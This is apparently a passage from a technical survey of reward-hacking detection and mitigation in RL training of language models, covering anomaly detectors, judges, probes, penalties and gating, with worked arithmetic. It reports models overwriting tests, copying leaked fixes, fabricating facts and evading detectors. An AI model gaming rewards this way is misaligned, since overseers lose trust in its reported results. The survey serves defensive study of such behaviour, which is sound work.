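| Highway merge, wrong quantity | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
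| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Each detector did poorly on at least one task, and one did worse than guessing on the epidemic task. The range may have worked better there because the problematic policies behaved unusually at only a few moments, and an average would dilute that unusual behavior.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic). All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first task, but no threshold did better than flagging every policy. Seven of the ten policies were problematic, so flagging all ten gives a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and the same F-1 score.

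These detectors evaluate a whole policy, so a developer can use them to decide whether to stop a run but not which rewards to discard. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, but warn that the policy would then be optimising against it.

### Unusual reward patterns

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) scored individual episodes instead. They ran five learning algorithms on 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. They combined six detectors, one of which looks for reward tampering by summarising each episode's rewards in ten numbers. These include the mean, variance, trend, correlation between successive rewards, and number of jumps larger than three standard deviations.

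An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then scores this summary. It builds many random trees, each of which picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the episodes into two groups and keeps splitting. An odd episode tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If it takes h splits on average, and c is the typical number for a dataset of that size, the anomaly score is

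2^(−h/c)

For 256 episodes, c is about 10, so an episode that separates after 10 splits scores 0.5 and one that separates after 4 scores 0.76.

Shihab and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores on the training data. Their detector therefore flags about a tenth of episodes resembling that data, even if none contains a hack.

Looking at the pattern of rewards over time can reveal some exploits that reward size alone would miss. The circling boat collected rewards of ordinary size, but perhaps at regular intervals, which the correlation feature would detect. This method can't detect an answer that overwrites its tests, because that answer receives only a single reward of 3.5.

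Another of the six detectors models sequences of three actions and flags episodes that are improbable under the model. A third flags extreme scores, and a fourth looks for unauthorised access to the code that computes the reward. The last two compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which developers don't have in ordinary training.

The combined system reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, and added about 4% to computing time. Because two of the detectors used the true reward, these figures probably overstate what the system could do in ordinary training. The paper at one point describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as non-hacking, which can't be right, because measuring recall requires some real hacks. For the other 13,091 episodes, the researchers counted an episode as a hack if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that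 this is circular, so they don't use those episodes to measure accuracy.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, the January 2026 revision of an earlier paper, describes stress tests that change the evaluator's input in a way that shouldn't affect the score, then score the rollout again. In the medical chat task of Wong and colleagues, a developer could delete the patient's suggested diagnosis before the grader reads the answer. If a wrong answer then loses its 0.5 reward, the reward came from agreeing with the patient.

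A stress test can reveal an exploit that earns an ordinary reward, but someone has to think of a change that exposes the exploit without affecting the quality of the answer. The method in the earlier version of the paper doesn't include a stress test, so the 78.4% and 81.7% reported there aren't evidence that stress tests work.

### Surprising rewards and high rewards

A detector can also compare each reward with a prediction. A model trained on trusted rollouts estimates the reward r̂(s, a) that action a should earn in situation s, and the suspicion score is |r − r̂(s, a)|, where r is the actual reward. If the model predicts 0.6 on a hard coding problem and the answer earns 3.5, the score is 2.9, and a threshold of 2 would flag the reward.

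The policy's first real solution to the problem would produce just as large a gap. If the predictor keeps training on new rollouts, it will also learn to predict 3.5 for answers that overwrite the tests, and the gap will close while the hack continues. Opryshko and colleagues therefore use a large gap only to trigger a closer check.

A cruder approach is to distrust the highest rewards, on the theory that the policy has pushed them beyond the range where the scoring is reliable. The sigmoid-reward study by Fu and colleagues gives this some support, since their reward model became less reliable at high outputs. But flagging the highest rewards would not separate hacks from correct solutions in the coding task, where both earn the same reward, and in the medical task it would discard the good answers and keep the bad ones.

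How far to trust high rewards therefore depends on the scorer. A developer can check this by grouping a sample of answers into bands by reward and measuring how well the rewards in each band agree with independent judgements. The developer needs to resample the top band as training continues, because the policy will keep producing new kinds of high-scoring answers.

### Outliers inside a reward model

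Before a reward model scores an answer, it converts the answer into a list of numbers called a latent representation. Two answers can have the same score but very different representations, so the representation may contain signs of hacking that the score does not.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model to make use of this. An ordinary reward model may rely on features such as length, which correlate with people's preferences in the training data but have little to do with quality. InfoRM limits how much its latent representation can contain. An encoder turns each answer into a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, and a second network scores a vector drawn from it. For each pair of answers, training maximises

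log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) − β · (KL_preferred + KL_rejected)

where each KL term measures how far an answer's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. The first term is the usual objective for a reward model. The second penalises storing information about the answers, so the encoder tends to keep only what helps to predict people's preferences. A larger β makes the penalty stricter.

Miao and colleagues then compared a chatbot's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4 to label hacked answers based on symptoms such as excessive caution, failure to address the request, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the hacked answers lay far from the original chatbot's answers in InfoRM's latent space. In reward models without the information limit, hacked answers were only weakly related to outliers in the latent space.

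To track this during training, they grouped the new answers into clusters C_1 to C_n. For each cluster they measured d_i, the distance from its centre to the nearest answer from the original chatbot, and added up

CSI = Σ |C_i| · d_i

where |C_i| is the number of answers in the cluster. If 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.5 and 10 form another at distance 20, this Cluster Separation Index is 45 + 200 = 245. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index rose sharply between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could use such a jump to stop training, though Miao and colleagues concede that the method reacts with some delay and requires generating answers to a separate set of test prompts.

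The index describes a whole batch of answers. The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, scores each answer separately by its Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the answer's latent vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors from the original chatbot's answers. The distance accounts for how much normal answers vary in each direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An answer 3 units from the mean along the first dimension has a distance of 1, while one 3 units away along the second has a distance of 6.

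If the original vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when this probability is below a threshold such as 0.01, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.03 in the two-dimensional example. They measure how severe the hacking is by the share of flagged answers, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

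Hacked answers had much larger distances than other answers across four language models and 15 datasets. This is broad evidence, but GPT-4 identified the hacked answers using a list of fairly obvious symptoms, so the result doesn't show that a persuasive wrong answer would also be an outlier. If the encoder represents it the same way as a good answer, the distance will be small.

The threshold of 0.01 implies a false-positive rate of 1% only if the Gaussian assumption holds and legitimate answers still resemble those of the original chatbot. Legitimate answers mostly did in these experiments, which trained chatbots to be more helpful and less harmful. If a policy learns a new way to solve problems, its legitimate answers might differ more from the original chatbot's.

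### Reading the rollout

The most direct evidence is usually the text of the rollout. In the coding task, a simple rule could flag any answer that defines run_tests(). For exploits without such a clear signature, a developer can have a language model read each rollout and rate how suspicious it looks.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tried to match such a judge with a much smaller model. They used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of transcripts from AI agents working on command-line tasks. Each transcript has yes-or-no labels for whether the agent received a reward, whether it earned the reward through an exploit, and whether the prompt told it to hack.

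A network of about 14 million parameters turns each transcript into a point on a sphere. The training loss pushes two transcripts further apart the more labels they differ on. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, then estimates the probability of a hack from the point's position. The network trained for 15 hours on a laptop, and no task appeared in both the training and test data.

| Detector and input | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives (%) |
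|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judge, 442 transcripts | 0.951 | 71.3 |
| Small network, same 442 transcripts | 0.965 | 90.6 |
| Small network, full test set of 690 | 0.947 | 83.0 |
| Small network, agent's reasoning removed | 0.621 | 8.5 |
| Small network retrained without reasoning | 0.763 | 22.8 |
| Language-model judges, reasoning removed (benchmark's figures) | 0.917 | 44.0 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both detectors scored the same 442 transcripts. These exclude agents that the experimenters told to hack but that didn't. The judge rated those agents highly suspicious, with a median score of 0.94, apparently because their reasoning discussed the instruction. This is a serious source of false positives if a model discusses cheating and then decides against it.

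Belenky and colleagues estimate that a call to the judge costs about one cent and that the small network uses around a millionth of a dollar of electricity. They didn't measure either cost. At one cent per rollout, judging a batch of 256 would add $2.56 to every training step, so the difference could matter in a long run.

The small network depends heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions. Without this text, its recall falls from 83.0% to 8.5%, and retraining recovers only part of the loss. The commands still contain some evidence. Detected hacks often included searches for the program that checks the solution, while missed hacks mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and reading files.

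Part of the network's success may also come from how the benchmark was built. The hacks came from agents that experimenters had told to hack, and a language model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove references to that instruction. The legitimate transcripts apparently weren't rewritten. A network trained on these labels could learn to recognise the rewriter's style, which would also explain why it does so badly without the text. Belenky and colleagues removed 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten transcripts because traces of the instruction remained, but that wouldn't remove differences in style.

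The detector was also easy to mislead. When another language model rephrased the reasoning in 30 detected hacks, the detector missed 7 of them. In an artificial sequence built to look harmless, changing one token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877. The detector stayed fixed in these tests and the agents weren't learning to avoid it, so the results don't show how accurate it would remain during training.

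### When normal behaviour changes

Detectors that look for anomalies need a reference for normal behaviour, and it is hard to choose one while the policy is learning. Suppose that every answer in a batch earns either 0.5 or 3.5, and a rule flags rewards more than three standard deviations above the batch mean. If a share p of the answers earns 3.5, each of those rewards lies

√((1 − p) / p)

standard deviations above the mean. For p = 5% this is about 4.4, so the rule flags them. At 10% it is exactly 3, and at 50% it is only 1. If the 3.5s come from overwritten tests, the rule stops flagging the hack once it spreads to a tenth of the batch.

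A developer could freeze the mean and standard deviation at the 5% stage. The rule would then keep flagging rewards of 3.5 however common they became, but it would also flag every real solution the policy later learned to write. The trusted policy in Polynomaly has the same drawback, because it is acceptable but may not be the best possible, and a better policy has to behave differently in at least some situations.

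A classifier trained on known hacks doesn't treat every change as suspicious, but it needs examples, and the agent may learn an exploit unlike any of them. Belenky and colleagues used transcripts from only three agent models and didn't test their detector on others.

An anomaly score alone can't show whether an unusual rollout is a hack, because that depends on the intended reward. In the coding task, a developer would have to run the flagged answer against the original tests to find out.

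## Dropping, zeroing or penalising flagged samples

When a detector flags a rollout, the developer can leave it out of the policy update (screening), give it the reward of a failed attempt, or subtract so much reward that it ranks below a failure. These options differ in what they teach the policy, not only in severity. Under group normalisation, changing one reward also changes the advantages of all the other answers to the prompt.

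### One group of eight answers

Suppose a group contains two genuine successes, two hacks and four failures. Successes and hacks earn a reward of 1, failures earn 0, and the detector has flagged only the two hacks.

| Treatment of the two hacks | Each success | Each hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dropped from the group | +1.41 | no update | −0.71 |
| Reward cut to 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
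| Reward set to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward set to −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Dropping the hacks leaves six answers, which the algorithm compares only with each other. The update neither rewards nor penalises hacking directly, but the frequency of hacking can still change. In a simplified policy that chooses only between succeeding, hacking and failing, with the frequencies in this group, the update makes failing less likely. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, some of the probability that failing loses goes to hacking. Hacks become more common in this policy while failures outnumber successes, and rarer once successes outnumber failures.

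Setting the hacks' rewards to 0 makes hacking no more rewarding than failing. It also gives the successes their largest advantage, because they are now the only two of the eight answers that earn a reward.

Setting the rewards of flagged samples to −1 discourages hacking most strongly, but the failures are then exactly at the group mean. The policy still learns to prefer successes, but it isn't directly discouraged from failing.

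Cutting the reward to 0.5 is the weakest treatment in the table, and it still reinforces the hacks. If a share h of the group are hacks that each get reward x, a share s are successes that get 1, and the rest get 0, the mean reward is s + hx. A hack scores above the mean when x > s / (1 − h). The right-hand side is the success rate among the other answers. Here that rate is two in six, so hacks are reinforced at a reward of 0.5 but discouraged at 0.25.

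The choice matters even more on a problem the policy can't yet solve. Suppose the group has two hacks and six failures, and the failures get a reward of 0. Any positive reward, however small, gives the hacks an advantage of +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of shrinking the reward. Setting the hacks to 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the group provides no learning signal. Setting them to −1 gives the hacks −1.73 and the failures +0.58, which makes failed answers more likely.

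In value-based learning, designers face a similar choice between discarding a bad transition and storing it with a lower reward. Gradient routing confines the effect of flagged data to one part of the network.

### Why screening with perfect labels failed

Wong and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of screening and penalties. Their paper extends a December 2025 blog post with an earlier version of the coding task and preliminary results. They trained Qwen3-4B without written reasoning and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. Each run lasted 400 steps, or 200 in a third task, writing biographies. They counted a coding run as hacked if exploits came to outnumber correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half the untrained model's rate.

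Screening left flagged answers out of the group's mean and standard deviation and set their policy-gradient loss to zero. A separate penalty for drifting from the starting model still applied to those answers, so they still contributed to the update.

To separate the effect of screening from the quality of the detector, they screened with perfect labels, obtained by running the original tests. This removed every real hack from the policy-gradient update, but hacking still emerged in four of the ten seeds.

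The explanation is their definition of a hack, which covers only answers that overwrite run_tests(), pass their own version of it and fail the original tests. Answers that overwrite run_tests() are therefore not flagged if they also contain a correct solution, or if they fail even the tests they wrote themselves. Leaving these answers unflagged is correct, but it keeps examples of overwriting in the training data. In a run that Wong and colleagues examined, such answers eventually made up most of those that passed screening.

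Go back to the group of eight, and suppose that one of the two successes also overwrites the tests. Three answers now contain the overwriting code: that success and the two hacks. Adding up their advantages gives a rough idea of whether the update favours overwriting:

| Treatment of the two hacks | Summed advantage of the three overwriting answers |
|---|---|
| None | +3.00 |
| Dropped | +1.41 |
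| Set to 0 | +0.58 |
| Set to −1 | −1.41 |

Dropping the hacks leaves only one answer that overwrites the tests, and that answer is successful, so the update reinforces overwriting. Once the policy routinely overwrites the tests, any problem it fails to solve can become a hack. Giving the hacks a reward of 0 still reinforces overwriting in this group, but less strongly. Only penalising them discourages overwriting overall.

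A developer could avoid this by dropping or penalising every answer that overwrites the tests, whatever the outcome, but some correct solutions would then lose their reward. For their later experiments, Wong and colleagues paired screening with a detector set to flag generously, so that it would also catch many attempted hacks. A false positive under the strict definition can therefore be useful if the flagged answer contains the behaviour that leads to hacking.

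### Random and systematic errors

Nobody has perfect labels outside an experiment, so Wong and colleagues tested two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They trained it on examples of deception and similar behaviour from unrelated datasets. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. They gave it a description of the task and of reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole. In the standard setup, a flagged answer lost 3.0, the reward for a correct solution. A caught hack therefore got 0.5, the same as a failed answer that compiles. This corresponds to setting the reward to 0 in the group of eight.

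The model still hacked the reward in most runs. With the judge, final performance was only slightly better than the untrained model's, and with the probe it was slightly worse. Both were well below the performance of a model trained without the loophole.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy, and left the model at least as good at the task. Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn, but if a detector always misses a certain kind of hack, the policy can learn to produce that kind and collect the full reward every time. They conclude that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

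They also calculated the average reward for each strategy. With the 90% detector, a hack gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt gets the usual 1.55 minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25, so training should favour honesty.

The same calculation works for any detector. Let s be the solve rate, ρ the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, and let each flag cost w times the reward for a correct solution. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3wf on average and a hack earns 3.5 − 3wρ. The honest attempt pays better when

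w(ρ − f) > 1 − s

At a solve rate of 35% and the standard penalty (w = 1), recall has to exceed the false-positive rate by more than 0.65. Here is how the detectors scored on held-out coding answers before training:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.41 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.48 |
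| Qwen3 235B judge | 0.67 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 0.67 | 0.042 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 0.84 | 0.111 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 0.87 | 0.047 | 0.82 |

The probe never reaches 0.65, and the Qwen3 judge falls just short of it. Neither would have made hacking clearly unprofitable, even if its accuracy had held up throughout training. So the policy adapting to them may not fully explain why they failed.

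The arithmetic does not always predict how training turns out. The 70% detector gives a difference of only 0.4, so hacking should have brought more reward (1.4 against 0.65), but this detector did no worse than the real ones, although runs with the real detectors often hacked. The GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 judges have almost identical figures in the table, but models trained with GLM 5.1 finished at 19.4% on the coding task, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3. Wong and colleagues found that the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

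The table also shows that a threshold can transfer poorly. The loose setting was meant to give a 10% false-positive rate on the probe's validation data, but it flagged almost 40% of legitimate coding answers.

A probe trained on examples of the actual hack did much better. Wong and colleagues took the examples from three unmonitored runs that had learned to overwrite the tests. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, none hacked, and the probe also suppressed hacking on the seven new seeds. But to build such a detector, a developer must let the policy hack first and then recognise what it did. Wong and colleagues think repeating a run with the same seed is probably too expensive for most production training.

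### How large the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty in the coding task from half to twice the reward for a correct solution. They also compared a fixed penalty for flagged answers with one proportional to the detector's score. The proportional penalty takes some reward from nearly every answer, including honest ones that look only slightly suspicious.

They measure each setup's strength as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking begins. Stronger setups tended to have fewer hacked runs (correlation −0.65). Light penalties and detectors with low recall didn't stop hacking at all.

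The inequality above shows why half weight was unlikely to work. With w = 0.5 and a solve rate of 35%, ρ − f would have to exceed 1.3, but it can't be larger than 1. Even with a perfect detector, a hack would earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, more than the 1.55 from an honest attempt. At double weight, ρ − f only has to exceed 0.325, which it does at the probe's standard threshold.

When Wong and colleagues combined double weight with the proportional penalty, 40% of the runs collapsed and the policy stopped solving problems. The average penalty had grown almost as large as the reward for a correct solution, so the detector's scores obscured the information about correctness. Wrong answers with little or no penalty then ranked above other wrong answers in their group, and the updates made them more common. The same thing happens in the group with two hacks and six failures, where a reward of −1 for the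 hacks gave the failures a positive advantage. False positives make the problem worse because they can take reward away from honest attempts.

Such collapses were rare, occurring in 12 of the project's 670 runs, and two of those 12 used a different reward scheme that gave partial credit. But a developer who tracked only the hacking rate would mistake a collapsed run for a success.

Screening puts the least pressure on the policy because it doesn't train the policy away from flagged answers. Screening with the probe completely prevented one of the two forms of evasion that Wong and colleagues measured, but the policy still hacked through the other. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

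Developers might be able to adjust the penalty during training instead of guessing its weight in advance. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that comes from hacking. A developer can then train on the clean part alone, which removes the incentive to hack, or also subtract the hacking part, which actively discourages hacking. A further variant limits the average hacking part, raising the penalty's weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when hacking is under control. This relies on the estimate of the hacking part staying accurate as the policy changes.

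### Easier problems

One term in the inequality, 1 − s, doesn't involve the detector. It shrinks when the policy solves more problems honestly, so a weaker detector is enough. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing hard problems with easier ones while keeping the dataset the same size. The model's starting score was 20% on the standard set, 38% on a medium one and 49% on an easy one.

Only 60% of the unmonitored runs on the easy set hacked, instead of all of them. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, and the final models scored about 4 points higher on the same test problems. Runs with a probe or a judge also improved. Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether hacking had only been delayed, and saw only minor changes.

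Without a detector, a hack still receives the full reward of 3.5 however easy the problems are, so average reward can't explain why some unmonitored runs never hacked. Group normalisation is a likely reason. A first hack among 15 failed answers gets an advantage of about +3.9, as in the earlier example. If eight of those 15 answers are correct instead, the hack gets only +0.88, the same as each correct answer. The hack then has much less influence on the update, and most of the reinforcement goes to honest solutions.

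This is easy for developers to use because it doesn't require them to know what the hack looks like. But it conflicts with a common reason for doing reinforcement learning, which is to improve a model on problems it mostly can't solve yet. A curriculum that starts easy and gets harder might reconcile the two. Wong and colleagues recommend one, but their experiments compared fixed datasets.

### Results on medical advice and biographies

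They then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the detector's threshold to raise recall, used easier problems and a more capable judge, and replaced the probe's penalty with screening.

In the medical task, where the policy learns to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, the original probe didn't reduce hacking. The improved probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut the rate by 23.2 points without lowering performance. The improved probe's performance loss was surprisingly small, given that its threshold had flagged 48% of legitimate answers, along with 75% of hacks, in a test before training.

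The biography task gave more mixed results. The model writes a paragraph about a famous person, and its reward combines the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supports and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of claims counts double. The policy learned to invent facts, although adding true ones could also have raised its score.

| Training | Detail (0 to 1) | Correctness (0 to 1) | Quality (0 to 1) |
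|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted double, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, to zero under the study's definition (correctness below 0.20 and detail above 0.70). But correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward counted detail once. Correcting the weight on detail would have worked better than using the judge to counter the resulting hacking, if the designers had known the weight was wrong.

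The improved probe barely helped. It had caught 68% of hallucinations in earlier tests but caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training. Screening and easier prompts, which had helped in the medical task, made its results slightly worse.

Wong and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract for ICML 2026 that their improvements cut hacking in these two tasks from 70–100% to 0%. In the full paper, they claim only that some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training, and they add that no method fully prevented it without affecting performance.

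They advise choosing robust judges whose errors don't follow a pattern, preferring larger judges, and accepting more false positives to get higher recall. They recommend screening over penalties when using a probe. They stress that none of this replaces careful design of the task and its reward.

All the results come from one four-billion-parameter model and from loopholes that the experimenters fully understood. Larger models may find more sophisticated exploits, and hacks in real training are likely to be more varied and harder to label. Screening also failed in four of ten coding runs even with perfect labels, which weakens the recommendation to use it. Its success depends on the detector also flagging the behaviour that surrounds the hack.

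### Penalties in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on a simpler task with a nearly perfect detector. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and a separate calculation checks whether the model solved the original problem.

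The mitigation experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which didn't hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. It did hack when it was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger model. Roughly 1.2% of those solutions cheated, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. With this fine-tuning and no countermeasures, the final model hacked on more than 96% of problems.

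The penalty reduces the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, so a detected hack still earns more than a failure. Even so, every penalty brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's real success rate recovered and kept improving during training.

This worked even though a hack worth 0.5 still had a positive advantage in the group of eight, which is also the group size that Khalifa and colleagues used. A reduced hack beats the mean only while 1 − p exceeds the success rate among the other answers. A penalty of 0.75 therefore starts to discourage hacking on a problem once the policy solves it in more than a quarter of its honest attempts, while a penalty of 0.25 does so only above three quarters. This would explain why larger penalties did better. The remaining hacks might come from problems that the policy never solves, where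 no penalty below 1 gives a hack a negative advantage.

Khalifa and colleagues treat p = 1 as training directly on the true reward, which would require checking the correctness of every answer. They argue that a smaller penalty needs only a comparison of the files before and after, since a model can't pass without a real solution unless it edits something it shouldn't. But that comparison would work equally well with p = 1, so it's a pity they stopped at 0.75. The comparison would also flag correct solutions that edited the test file, which still get full reward under their formula. Experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest that flagging those answers might help.

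Other countermeasures suppressed hacking just as well but lowered the real success rate more. When the prompt strictly forbade tampering, the rate fell to zero, and with milder wording it settled near 40%. Telling the model about the loophole during training and removing the hint afterwards nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but the success rate dropped early in training and recovered only partly.

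The best result came when Khalifa and colleagues dropped flagged samples one stage earlier, removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning and then running the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. Developers can do this filtering once, on a fixed dataset, with no policy adapting to the detector. But it doesn't help with hacks that a policy discovers by itself, and two of the eight models in the study learned to hack without any fine-tuning.

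The penalty also reduced hacking on other coding tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that only reproduced those tests' answers fell as the penalty increased, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. A language model labelled the solutions, and its labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators. The original model's rate on HumanEval was 3%, so the rate after penalised training was still about five times as high.

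### Zeroing hacks in production training

Xiaomi's technical report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a family of large open models, describes the same kind of intervention in full-scale training. Each training step uses about 25,000 rollouts, 16 for each of 1,568 prompts. Many involve long coding tasks in which an agent has to fix a bug in a real software project. The projects are public, so someone has often already published the fix. Early versions of the model learned to look it up, which let them pass the tests without working out the fix themselves.

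During training, a separate grading agent examines groups of answers to the same coding task. It can read the code, compare the attempts and run further tests. If it confirms that a rollout relied on an external or leaked solution, the system sets that rollout's reward to 0, the same as a failure, and recomputes the group's statistics. Xiaomi subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in the group of eight, each success would get +0.75 and each hack or failure −0.25.

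The order of the steps matters. If the system kept the old mean of 0.5 and changed only the hacks, the successes would still get +0.5. Recomputing the mean gives them more credit, because they now count as two successes out of eight. The system then shifts some of this credit from lower-quality passing solutions to better ones.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both the larger and smaller models. This is useful evidence that a developer can run such checks at scale, but it is hard to say how much hacking actually took place.

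At 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% would be about 500 hacks, counting only those the grader confirmed. If the grader caught half of all hacks, about 500 more would have kept their full reward. A low, steady figure could mean hacking was rare or that the grader was missing most of it.

The grader also checks only coding tasks, and only groups in which some rollouts pass and others fail. If all 16 rollouts in a group copied a leaked fix, they would all pass and the grader would never check them. For some tasks with high pass rates, a different method scores each rollout against criteria written in advance. When the grader's output is unusable, the system uses the original advantages, so any hacks in that group keep their credit.

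The definition of a hack is also narrow. It covers relying on a leaked or external answer, but not other ways to pass tests without doing good work. In separate audits, Xiaomi found that policies trained without the online grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration files specifically for the evaluation. The grader may rank such solutions lower, but they wouldn't count as confirmed hacks.

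The low figure also can't be attributed to the zeroing alone. Before training, Xiaomi removed later versions of the code from each project's history, deleted leftover files that might reveal the solution and blocked network access. It then had another agent search for remaining exploits, fixed what the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. The model had also trained on corrected examples of earlier hacks. Xiaomi compared runs with and without the online grader, but the grader also ranks solutions by quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of setting hacks to zero.

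Closing the loophole can be simpler than judging each use of it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a training system for AI agents, reports very similar hacks, in which agents found the finished code in a project's history or downloaded it. One countermeasure was to allow network connections only to an approved list of services. An agent that attempts a blocked download gets no answer to copy. If it then fails the task, the ordinary reward is already low, so no cheating detector is needed.

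## Reducing a reward in proportion to doubt

Dropping or penalising flagged rollouts requires a threshold, and two rollouts on either side of it get very different treatment even if the detector can hardly tell them apart. Soft gating removes the threshold by multiplying each reward by a trust score:

R_gated = R · A^γ

R is the proxy reward, A is the trust score, from 0 (certainly an exploit) to 1 (certainly genuine), and γ sets how sharply doubt reduces the reward. With R = 0.9 and γ = 2, the reward falls to 0.73 for a response with a trust score of 0.9, and to 0.06 for one with a trust score of 0.25.

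When γ = 1, the reward equals the response's expected worth, R · A, if A is an accurate probability that the response is genuine and an exploit is worth nothing to the designers. A higher γ adds caution by reducing rewards further, and most of the extra reduction applies to doubtful responses.

### Where zero lies

Multiplying a reward by a number between 0 and 1 moves it towards zero, which lowers it only if it was positive. If R is −2 and γ is 2, a trust score of 0.9 gives −1.62 and a trust score of 0.25 gives −0.13, so the more suspicious response gets the higher reward.

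Even when every reward is positive, the position of zero determines how much the trust score counts relative to quality. Suppose a mediocre response has a reward of 0.2 and trust of 0.8, and a good one has a reward of 0.9 and trust of 0.75. Gating with γ = 2 gives 0.13 and 0.51, so the good response stays ahead. If the reward model adds 10 to every score, the gated rewards become 6.5 and 6.1, and the mediocre response ranks higher. A developer therefore has to fix the scale before gating, so that a worthless response earns roughly zero. A saturating function such as the sigmoid at least keeps rewards between 0 and 1.

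Group normalisation can undo a gate just as it can undo a cap. A hack whose reward falls from 1 to 0.06 keeps its full advantage if every other answer in the group earns 0.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with a detector called the auditor. The auditor is a network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response is genuine. Beigi and colleagues train it in competition with a language model, the hacker, which learns to produce responses that earn high rewards and that the auditor still rates as likely to be genuine. The auditor is trained on the hacker's responses and on responses that people preferred in the reward model's training data. After this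 training, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and use it to gate the rewards of a new policy.

They don't discuss negative rewards. The high-scoring responses in their detection test averaged rewards of about 0.9, where the sign problem doesn't arise. They also trained the policy with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't normalise rewards within each group.

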